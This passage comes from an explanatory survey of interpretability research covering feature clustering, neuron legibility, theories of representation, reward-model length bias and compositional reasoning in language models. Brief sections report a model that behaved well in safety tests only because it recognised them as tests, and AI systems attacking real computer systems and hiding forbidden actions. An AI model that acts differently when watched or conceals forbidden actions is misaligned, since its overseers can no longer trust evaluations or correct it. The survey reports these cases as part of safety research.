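where u and v are the similarities of the inputs and the outputs. If u is 0.9 and v is 0.1, the result is 0.18, well below the ordinary average of 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore tend to end up in different groups. On questions about state capitals, with 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. But the groups were not clearly separate. On a scale from −1 to 1, their separation was 0.07, and the researchers had to choose the number of groups themselves.

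One language model then writes several descriptions of each group, and another uses each description to predict the group's numbers. The system keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the true values. On eight groups from the capitals task, the average correlation for input tokens was 0.77 with automatic descriptions and 0.78 with human labels. For effects on the output, it was 0.81 with automatic descriptions and 0.65 with human labels. The automatic descriptions had an advantage because the system chose them for their score on this test, whereas people didn't write their labels to help a model predict numbers.

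Two other methods start from descriptions or from new prompts. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives a language model the descriptions of a graph's features and has it group them. On two-step questions about capitals, the model produced a group for the intermediate step on 97 of 100 prompts. This is a good result for such a simple method, but the task is easy for a language model, which has already learned that Dallas is in Texas. The paper also tests the method where there is no known answer. It annotates 200 graphs of Wikipedia text and has a language model flag those that deserve a person's attention.

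*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write four or five variants of the original prompt that keep its structure but change its content. Comparing a feature's activity across the variants can help choose between labels that all fit its activity on the original prompt. For instance, if a feature is active for Dallas but not for Oakland, "Texas" is a better label than "a US state".

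### Neurons or learned features

Transcoders and autoencoders are worth training only if the network's own neurons are poor units of explanation. The usual argument that neurons are poor units starts from the fact that some respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If superposition is the cause, researchers need a learned dictionary to separate the concepts.

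In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this argument in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped find the early examples of tangled neurons, so the essay partly corrects the author's own work. Cammarata concluded that most neurons are legible and that researchers should study the network directly. The Information called the research controversial in a headline.

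Cammarata's most direct evidence comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audits examined the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, because each side can have its own role. About 90% of these sides had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, the median neuron in a one-layer Anthropic model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

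The essay attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. Some neurons appeared to have a second role because the tools used to study them looked only at the preceding text. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, seemed to have unrelated uses but was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Other neurons start with a narrow role and take on broader ones during training, which Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these were unrelated concepts.

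Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, smaller networks used coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated concepts together. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated concepts, at least in image models of this type.

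The percentages for language models are less reliable. Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor considers. Recursive generalisation makes this harder to settle, because someone looking for a connection may see one between almost any two uses of a neuron. A stricter test would have auditors predict a neuron's other uses before seeing them, or check whether they find equally convincing connections between randomly paired concepts.

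Even if all the neurons in an MLP block had clear meanings, their outputs could still interfere with each other in the residual stream, because it has fewer dimensions than the block has neurons.

Work on circuits supports using neurons for at least some purposes. *ADAG* cites an earlier result from 2026 that circuits made of MLP neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features, which weakens the case that short explanations require dictionaries. Neuron graphs of Llama 3.1 8B also contain the same two steps for state capitals that Lindsey and colleagues found with learned features in Haiku. *ADAG* also found groups of neurons responsible for Llama's harmful medical advice in response to a prompt, and changing their activity could steer the model.

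The two sides disagree less in practice than in theory. Ameisen and colleagues write that the rest of their method would work with neurons and still give useful insights, but they consider cross-layer features clearer and their graphs simpler. They also observe that neurons are easier to interpret when they are more strongly active. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about weak activations, which a researcher can ignore when labelling a neuron but which together may still affect the output.

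### Two laboratories change their aims

Two of the laboratories that had tried to understand whole networks have moved away from that goal, though Cammarata is more optimistic about it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, tries the simplest methods first, and measures progress on concrete tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer networks completely.

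The team was disappointed with the progress of full reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's. It lists several obstacles:

- Learned dictionaries leave large approximation errors, which show no sign of going away.
- Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret.
- Superposition, particularly across layers, remains a problem.
- Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, such as those of large models that act as agents and write long chains of reasoning.

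The post draws heavily on the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, to which it devoted much of 2024. The team had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with few features, but it was unclear what a lower error meant for understanding a model. The team learned more from concrete tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but found this was mostly false. It still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as features that show whether a model knows facts about a person or place. It recommends building a dataset instead when studying something already identified.

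The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but only because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The DeepMind team concludes that partial understanding can be useful. It still regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and wants to judge it by the same practical results.

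Anthropic, which had developed attribution graphs, followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had focused mainly on understanding networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now prioritises detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

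One of Lindsey's reasons is that safety work is becoming more urgent. Models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents need to know what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it, even if they cannot trace every step of the computation.

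## What makes an internal state about something

When researchers label a state "spider" or "the answer is polite", they make a claim about what it means. Evidence that the state carries information and affects the output supports such a claim but doesn't settle it. In machine learning, "representation" often means any activation between input and output. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word only for a state that stands for something, and they distinguish the state itself (the vehicle) from what it stands for (the content). For example, a paper map of Toronto is a vehicle, and the city's street layout is its content.

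### Information, use and error

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three conditions for a state to represent a property P, which Geiger and colleagues later adopted:

- Information: the state carries information about P.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the state can be wrong about P.

Suppose a language model correctly answers "eight" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and a researcher labels one of its states "spider". The usual measure of the first condition is mutual information, which is how much the state h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

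I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe gives a lower limit on the information h carries about Z, because the probe's expected loss cannot be smaller than H(Z | h). If Z is whether a prompt concerns spiders, and half of the prompts do, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that h carries at least 0.8 bits about Z.

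Carrying information about something isn't enough to make an internal state about it. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that a map also carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but nobody navigating with the map relies on that. Information doesn't explain errors either. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person whose glasses flip the image, so that they reach left for an object on their right, even though their visual states carry as much information about the object's position as they did without the glasses.

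To test the second condition, Harding proposes an intervention that makes P harder for every plausible probe to read but leaves readings of other properties almost unchanged. The output should then get worse in a way that fits P. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Erasing the information that the subject is singular should bring the two closer to 50% each. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the intervention has changed the tense and left the grammatical number intact.

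However, researchers cannot check every other property, and a single activation can carry information about many. If two properties always occur together, it may be impossible to erase information about one without erasing information about the other. Harding allows that the content may then be genuinely indeterminate.

The third condition applies to the model's mistakes. In a hypothetical example from Harding, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that one of its states represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher shifts that state until probes classify the word as a noun, then checks whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence. The state can misrepresent the word's part of speech only if it tracks parts of speech in general.

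Yetman's own list of conditions leaves out misrepresentation, and Geiger and colleagues show why misrepresentation is hard to establish. In their example, a network judges whether two faces have the same expression, as one step in a larger task. If one mismatched pair puts the network in the state it normally enters for matching pairs, and the network gives the wrong answer, it seems natural to say the state misrepresents the pair. But one could also say the state means "matching, or this particular pair", in which case it is never wrong.

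The second description fits the network perfectly, so calling the state mistaken requires a reason to prefer the less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons. The simpler description may predict better, or a larger system may treat the network's answer as an error and correct it.

### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this difficulty the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates it with a state that is active when a dog is in view and also when a horse is in view in poor light. The state could mean "dog" and be wrong about the horse, or it could mean "dog or horse in poor light" and be right.

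Choosing the label that correlates best with the activations makes the problem worse. If dogs cause 95 of every 100 activations and dim horses cause the other 5, the label "dog" fits 95 and "dog or dim horse" fits all 100. If the label included every cause, no activation could count as an error.

Suppose an internal state activates for dogs and also for horses in dim light. Under the simplest causal theory, a state means whatever causes it, so this one means "dog or horse in dim light". Fodor's solution was to compare the two causal links. Horses in dim light activate the state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would activate it even if horses never did. The state therefore means "dog". This would be difficult to test in a neural network, because retraining the network to break one link could easily change the other.

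Teleological theories instead explain what a state means by what it is for. On Fred Dretske's account, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If the state came to control behaviour because it indicated dogs, it means "dog", even if horses often set it off. Ruth Millikan's account focuses on a state's consumers, the parts of the system that respond to it. Suppose the state makes a robot throw a stick for an animal to fetch. This normally works only if the animal is a dog, so the state means "dog". Nicholas Shea also considers how a state helps a system perform a task reliably, but he allows the state's function to come from learning or design as well as evolution.

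These theories make content depend on history, so two identical brains could differ in content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact copy of a living person. If content requires an evolutionary history, the copy's brain states have no content, even though they work exactly like the original's. Shea accepts that the copy would have no settled content at first, but argues that it could acquire some by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback.

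A trained network does have a history, since training keeps the connections that reduce its errors, but it is unclear what function this history gives a particular state. Early training rewards a language model for predicting words, so the function of the "spider" state could be to indicate that words about spiders are likely, not that spiders are present. Later training rewards other things. Harding adds that it is uncertain whether learning from examples within a prompt can establish a function at all.

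Harding avoids the problem by letting the researcher specify a task and asking what a state represents relative to it. This is enough to explain a model's mistakes on a test, but it leaves open whether the state means anything apart from the researcher's choice of task.

### Labels from inputs and labels from effects

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) observes that most theories of content rely on the information a state carries, on how the system uses the state, or on both. Methods for labelling features divide in a similar way. The usual method uses the texts that activate a feature, while others use the words the feature makes the model more likely to produce.

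*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that was active mainly on text about business and competition but promoted words about war. A good label needs both facts, which together suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social contexts, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

The researchers compared both kinds of label for 100 autoencoder features from Gemma 2. They included only labels that had passed two tests, one for fitting the feature's inputs and one for fitting its effects.

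| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Effect label is a broader version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

In a larger test, a language model was shown three sets of texts and had to pick the set that Gemma 2 2B had written with a given feature amplified. For features of the residual stream, it chose correctly 49% of the time using input labels and 57% using labels based on the words the feature promotes, compared with 33% for guessing. Input labels were generally better for predicting what activates a feature, and combining the two kinds of label usually improved results on both tasks.

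The difference matters for controlling a model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that features whose associated words match their effect on the output are much more useful for steering than those whose words match their inputs. Some features may have no natural word label for either their inputs or their effect on the output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes how a feature can help direct attention between positions without corresponding to any recognisable token.

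Even a feature with a clear role may have no consistent effect on the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features in many contexts and compared how each removal changed Gemma 2 2B's logits. The changes for a given feature rarely lay along a single direction. They were especially scattered for features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, as expected if the copied word differs each time. A label such as "copy what came next" could still be right for such a feature, but one could not infer it from a list of the words the feature promotes.

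### Long or thorough?

Suppose a state in a reward model is active on long answers and raises their scores. It might represent length, or it might represent thoroughness and activate erroneously on padded answers.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for such a state in five reward models. They took correct answers to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model make them more verbose, raising the average to 477. They then subtracted the average activation for the short versions from the average for the long ones to get a direction for verbosity.

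One older model chose correct answers over wrong ones no more often than chance when both were of ordinary length, but much more often when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models penalised verbosity. Removing the verbosity direction reduced the bias in both cases. Models can therefore use the same property in opposite ways, so knowing what a state represents is not enough to know how a model uses it.

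These results don't show whether the state means "long" or "thorough", because a more verbose solution probably also explains more. A better test would include long answers that only repeat themselves and short answers that cover everything. If the state is active on the repetitive answers and inactive on the complete ones, "long" fits better. But someone could still argue that the state means "thorough" and that padding activates it by mistake, much as a person in poor light might mistake a horse for a dog.

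Theories of content can assign different meanings to this state. Suppose the people who rated the training answers wanted thoroughness, and longer answers tended to be more thorough. On a consumer-based theory, raising the score worked during training because the answers were thorough, so the state means "thorough" and misrepresents padded answers. On a simple causal theory, the state means "long" and represents padded answers correctly, and the mistake is rewarding length.

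The first reading suggests training the model to recognise thoroughness better, and the second suggests giving length less weight. "Long" is the safer label for an audit, because an auditor who uses it will correctly predict that padding raises the score.

Researchers can also choose a label first and then train a feature to match it. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *BiasReducer* that splitting an activation into sparse features doesn't determine which feature stands for which attribute. They therefore reserve one feature for length and train it to follow natural differences in word count. They use rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer to establish which direction means "longer", and a separate part of the training captures changes common to all the rewrites.

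The method then finds the direction C in which activations vary with this feature, and changes the reward head w to

w′ = w − λ [(w · C) / (C · C)] C

where λ sets the strength of the edit. With λ = 1, the new head ignores movement along C. Combining such edits for several attributes raised accuracy on three tests of superficial bias by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points across five reward models. This shows that the edits are useful, but the gains come from several attributes together and don't establish that the length feature responds to length alone.

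Length is sometimes relevant to quality. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models rely on several correlated superficial features, each of which carries some information about quality. A reward model that uses length as a sign of thoroughness will often be right, but length becomes less reliable once another model learns to pad its answers.

### Causes and considerations

A state can affect an output without its content making any difference. Yetman notes that a map can soak up spilled milk regardless of which streets it shows. Similarly, if a state labelled "polite" in a reward model adds a large vector to the residual stream, the normalisation step divides everything by a larger number, which changes the score. An unrelated vector with the same effect on the divisor would change the score in the same way.

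Politeness works as a consideration only if the score changes because the state carries the information that the answer is polite. One could test this by replacing the state in turn with one from another polite answer, one from a rude answer, and a random vector of the same size. Only the first replacement should preserve the effect. Harding's requirement that an output change in an expected way serves the same purpose, since it excludes changes caused by damage unrelated to the property.

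A state can pass this test and still be a bad reason for the score. For example, if a model consistently rewards length, then length works as a consideration in that model, even if the developers never wanted it to count.

### Beliefs and goals

A "polite" feature could be active because the answer is polite, because the user asked for a polite answer, or because the model aims to give one. Chalmers argues that interpretability therefore needs to identify propositional attitudes as well as concepts. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the answer is polite", and an attitude is a relation to it, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if the model represents the full proposition "there will be a war", it could be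 predicting a war, aiming for one or supposing one for the sake of argument.

Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would record a system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. A further stage, reason logging, would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. A reason log would show whether a model treated politeness as a reason for its score.

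Current methods are far from this. Sparse autoencoders mostly identify concepts, and some of their features may not represent concepts at all. For example, a feature that is active when a model flatters its user might reflect a tendency to flatter, without the model having any concept of flattery. Probes can test for a proposition, but reliably labelled examples can be hard to find, as in the work on deception. Chalmers also sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

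No complete theory explains what gives a state its content, and on many theories content depends partly on the system's environment, which its activations alone do not reveal. A complete log of a system's attitudes might also be infinite, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only attitudes that are currently active, or only the most significant ones.

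Some philosophers deny that AI systems have beliefs or desires at all. Chalmers replies that the project can use broader notions that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This avoids the dispute but makes the entries in a log less informative. Learning that a model has a "goal" in the thermostat's sense wouldn't show that it can plan or that it would pursue the goal in a new situation.

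### Whether content adds anything

A sceptic can object that a network's weights and activations already determine every output, so saying what they represent adds nothing to the causal explanation. The philosopher William Ramsey, whom Yetman quotes, complains that researchers now call almost any causal step between input and output a representation, which makes the word meaningless.

Yetman agrees that the word "representation" needs stricter conditions but argues that representations explain why behaviour is robust. In Shea's example, a squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many routes. A purely physical explanation would differ for each route, whereas one based on the squirrel's goal and its representation of its surroundings covers them all. Chalmers concedes that algorithmic explanations will often predict a system's behaviour better, but thinks they may miss such generalisations and fail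 to give reasons people can understand.

This reply is convincing when researchers can test predictions based on a label. A causal record of one prompt shows only that a state made "eight" more likely. If the state means "spider", it should also be active when the prompt describes a tarantula in French, and replacing it with an "ant" state should change the answer to "six". A label that passes many such tests summarises a large number of causal facts.

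The sceptic has a stronger case when two labels lead to the same predictions. "Dog" and "dog or dim horse" can both fit when a state is active and what it does, and differ only in whether responding to a dim horse counts as a mistake. An engineer who has decided that the system should detect dogs can correct its response to dim horses without settling what the state means.

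## How the meanings of parts combine into an answer

The label "spider" accounts for only part of the answer "eight". The model also has to represent that the question is about legs, and combine the two. Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but mean different things because the dog and the man switch roles.

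Researchers apply the word "compositional" to three things:

- Behaviour is compositional if a system responds correctly to new combinations of familiar parts.
- A representation is compositional if the internal state for a whole combines the states for its parts.
- A process is compositional if the system reaches its answer in steps that match the parts, such as identifying the spider before recalling how many legs it has.

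A system with enough memorised answers could pass any fixed test of behaviour without a compositional representation or process. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) describes a long-running debate over whether compositional behaviour in general requires compositional representations and processes.

### The argument from systematicity

The best-known argument that it does comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which appeared in 1988. Their target was connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple connected units. They defended the classical view, on which thinking means operating on symbols that have a structure, as sentences do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

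1. Thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Having a thought involves having a mental representation of it.
3. The only available explanation of systematicity is that the two representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements.
4. Connectionist representations have no such parts. A unit or pattern of activity may carry the label "John loves the girl", but the label's structure plays no role in what the network does.
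5. Therefore, the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first premise by comparing a speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. You can learn any page of a phrase book without the others, so you might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Vocabulary does work like a phrase book, since someone can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

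An older argument assumed that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could reject that premise, because nobody ever understands more than a finite number. Systematicity is harder to deny, because it concerns short sentences that people use every day.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion allows the brain to be a network of neurons, because they accept that a network could implement a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits run a program. To refute them, a critic has to show that a network behaves systematically without implementing a classical symbol system.

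### Binding words to roles

The main reply was to reject the fourth premise by constructing network states that do have parts. Smolensky (1987) described the tensor product representation in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* and developed it in a longer 1990 paper, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. The method multiplies the vector for each word (the filler) by a vector for its role, and adds up the products.

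Suppose that dog is (1, 0) and man is (0, 1). Adding the two vectors gives (1, 1) for both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so the sum doesn't show who bit whom. (The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out.)

Let the role of agent, the one who bites, be (1, 0), and the role of patient, the one who gets bitten, be (0, 1). The product of a filler and a role is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the filler's i-th number times the role's j-th number. The matrix for dog as agent has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the matrix for man as patient has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The sum of these two matrices represents "dog bites man".

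| Sentence | Sum of word vectors | Sum of filler-role products |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog bites man" | (1, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| "Man bites dog" | (1, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

Multiplying the matrix by the agent vector (1, 0) picks out the first column, which represents the agent. This column is (1, 0), the vector for dog, in "dog bites man" and (0, 1), the vector for man, in "man bites dog". Multiplying by the patient vector picks out the second column, which gives the other word.

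This simple recovery works because the role vectors have length one and are at right angles. *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, a Penn lecture on Smolensky's paper, gives linear independence as a weaker condition that also allows recovery. If the patient role is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the matrix for "dog bites man" has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), which is dog with some man mixed in. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) gives exactly (1, 0), which is dog, because that vector has a dot product of 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role.

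The representation takes up a lot of space, since binding a filler of 1,000 numbers to a role of 10 takes 10,000 numbers. But Smolensky notes that it "saturates gracefully" as structures get larger.

Multiplication can also hide similarities. "Dog as agent" and "man as agent" share a role, but the dot product of their matrices is 0, because it equals the dot product of the fillers (0) times the dot product of the roles (1). Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, argue that a brain relying on multiplication for binding could not achieve the compositionality of human thought and language.

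### Whether the parts have effects of their own

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin replied that Smolensky's solution doesn't work, partly because the parts of a representation must themselves have effects. When someone writes "dog bites man", the word "dog" is on the page, and a reader can respond to it. A network that stores the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains only those four numbers. A mathematician can recover the vectors for dog and agent from them, but neither vector is present as a separate state that could cause anything.

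Another objection is that tensor products allow a network to be systematic but don't require it. A designer could build a network that represents "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and McLaughlin wanted a theory from which systematicity follows as a matter of law. Hadley, a computer scientist who disputes this argument, points out that if it were correct, probably no existing connectionist system would meet the challenge.

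According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, the core of the connectionist reply is that networks can have both a combinatorial syntax and processes sensitive to it. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor was still objecting to a version of this reply in which vectors encode the tree structures of classical theory. If those trees explain the systematicity, the network looks like an implementation of a classical system, and if they don't, the systematicity still needs an explanation.

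The objection about effects is weaker when a later part of the network recovers a word's vector from the matrix. Suppose a layer multiplies the matrix by the agent vector. Its output is then the vector for dog, and replacing dog with man changes everything that depends on that output. Researchers can intervene on a trained model to test whether it contains such a mechanism. Most tests so far concern a simpler kind of composition, in which a model applies one function to the result of another, rather than the binding of words to roles.

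### The compositionality gap

A two-step question has the form

y = g(f(x))

For example, x could be a book, f(x) its author and y = g(f(x)) the author's year of birth. A model might know who wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* (John Boyne) and when Boyne was born (1971), but fail to give the year when asked when the book's author was born. Of the questions for which the model gets both steps right separately, the compositionality gap is the share it fails to answer correctly. If it knows both steps for 50 books but gets the year from the title for only 30 of them, the gap is 40%.

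Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on 18 tasks covering facts, arithmetic, translation, colours and spelling. Each prompt gave ten input-output examples and a new input, and the model had to answer immediately. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Across tasks, the share of questions on which the model knew both steps did not correlate with the share on which it also combined them.

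They also compared larger models on four of the tasks, with 100 questions each:

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Increasing model size narrowed the gap less and less, and Llama 3's gap was no smaller at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion. But part of the gap seems to come from the models having to infer the task from examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it. These models are well behind current ones, so the percentages are better evidence that the two abilities can differ than of how much they differ today.

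### Tasks with and without a visible middle step

A model that answers correctly may or may not have worked out f(x) on the way. To find out, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to the 3-billion-parameter Llama at every layer and every token position of the question. They recorded the reciprocal rank of the intermediate word, which is 1 if the word comes first in the lens's list and 0.1 if it comes tenth, and used the highest value across layers as a score for stepwise processing. They analyzed only questions where the model got both the steps and the combination right, which left 12 tasks with enough data.

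The intermediate answer was clearly visible in some tasks and absent in others. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared first. For example, "bogus" would lead to "authentic" and then "auténtico". When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared. Results differed even between adding 10 and doubling and adding 100 and doubling. Individual questions mostly scored low or high, with 82% either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

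Stepwise processing did not improve accuracy much. Across tasks, the stepwise processing score accounted for only 22% of the variance in accuracy (r² = 0.22), so the direct route can also work well.

The geometry of the embeddings was a much better predictor of the route. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether a single vector t turns inputs into answers:

answer ≈ x + t

Here x is the average input embedding of the question's tokens, and the answer is represented by its first token's row in the unembedding matrix. They fitted t on 100 examples per task, then measured how closely x + t matched the direction of the right answer on the remaining examples. The closer the match, the weaker the sign of an intermediate step (r² = 0.65). For four other models, r² was between 0.61 and 0.75.

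One explanation is that training builds some combinations into the embeddings, so the model can treat "film to director's year of birth" as a single relation. It would then need intermediate steps only for combinations it hasn't stored. But the result is a correlation across about a dozen tasks, and it depends on how the activations are decoded. The r² fell to 0.30 with a different decoder, which inserts each activation into another prompt and uses the model's output. The logit lens could also miss an intermediate that the model represents along directions unrelated to output words.

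A patching experiment provides some evidence that the visible intermediates have effects. Khandelwal and Pavlick took a state from a run that translates one word's opposite into German and inserted it into a run that translates another word's opposite into Spanish. If the state carries the first word's opposite, the model should favour the Spanish translation of that opposite. The model did shift towards that translation, but the German translation gained slightly more, so the state must also have carried something about the target language or the finished answer. The effects were smaller in runs without a visible intermediate, as expected if those runs skip the step.

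### Swapping a spider for an ant

Researchers at Anthropic tested the intermediate step more directly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and examined its middle layers with the J-lens, which gives each word the direction that makes the model more likely to say it. The J-lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

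The exchange works as follows. Let v₁ and v₂ be the two words' directions. The method finds the amounts c₁ and c₂ that best describe the activation h in terms of these directions, and swaps them:

h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂

Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (3, 0, 5). The activation contains 3 of "spider" and 0 of "ant", so swapping the amounts gives (1.8, 2.4, 5). The third number stays the same because both directions have a zero there. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts at every token position and across a range of layers so that the model could not restore "spider" from an unedited position.

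They then tested 50 two-step factual questions, each time replacing the intermediate with a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. General damage is unlikely to explain such specific changes, either here or in the swap of Texas for California in the Dallas example.

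Wang and Reid repeated the test on Qwen3.6-27B with 90 questions and got the expected change in 47 of them (52%). The model answered only 57 of the 90 correctly without any intervention, so some of the failures were probably due to the model lacking the relevant knowledge.

J-lens directions have a built-in advantage in changing what a model says, so Gurnee and colleagues also built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split each resulting direction into a part made of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

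| What they swapped | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The two words' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the averaged directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The J-lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance in these directions but produced most of the effect. The remainder had some effect too, but the last row indicates that this came mostly from changing the J-lens part in later layers. The original result is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of how the researchers chose the directions. It also fits the requirement that parts of a representation have their own effects, since changing one part redirects the answer in a way that depends on what that part stands for.

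### Adding "French" to "capital"

A successful swap doesn't prove that the model took two steps. Given the prompt "The capital of the country that makes champagne is", the model could form a general representation of Frenchness from "champagne", combine it with the requirement that the answer be a capital, and produce "Paris" without ever identifying France.

Suppose F, C, N and K are directions for French things, Chinese things, countries and capitals, all of length one and at right angles. The words are then sums of these directions:

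- France = F + N
- China = C + N
- Paris = F + K
- Beijing = C + K

If a model combines "champagne" and "capital" directly, its state is F + K. That state has a dot product of 2 with Paris and only 1 with France or Beijing, so the model answers "Paris".

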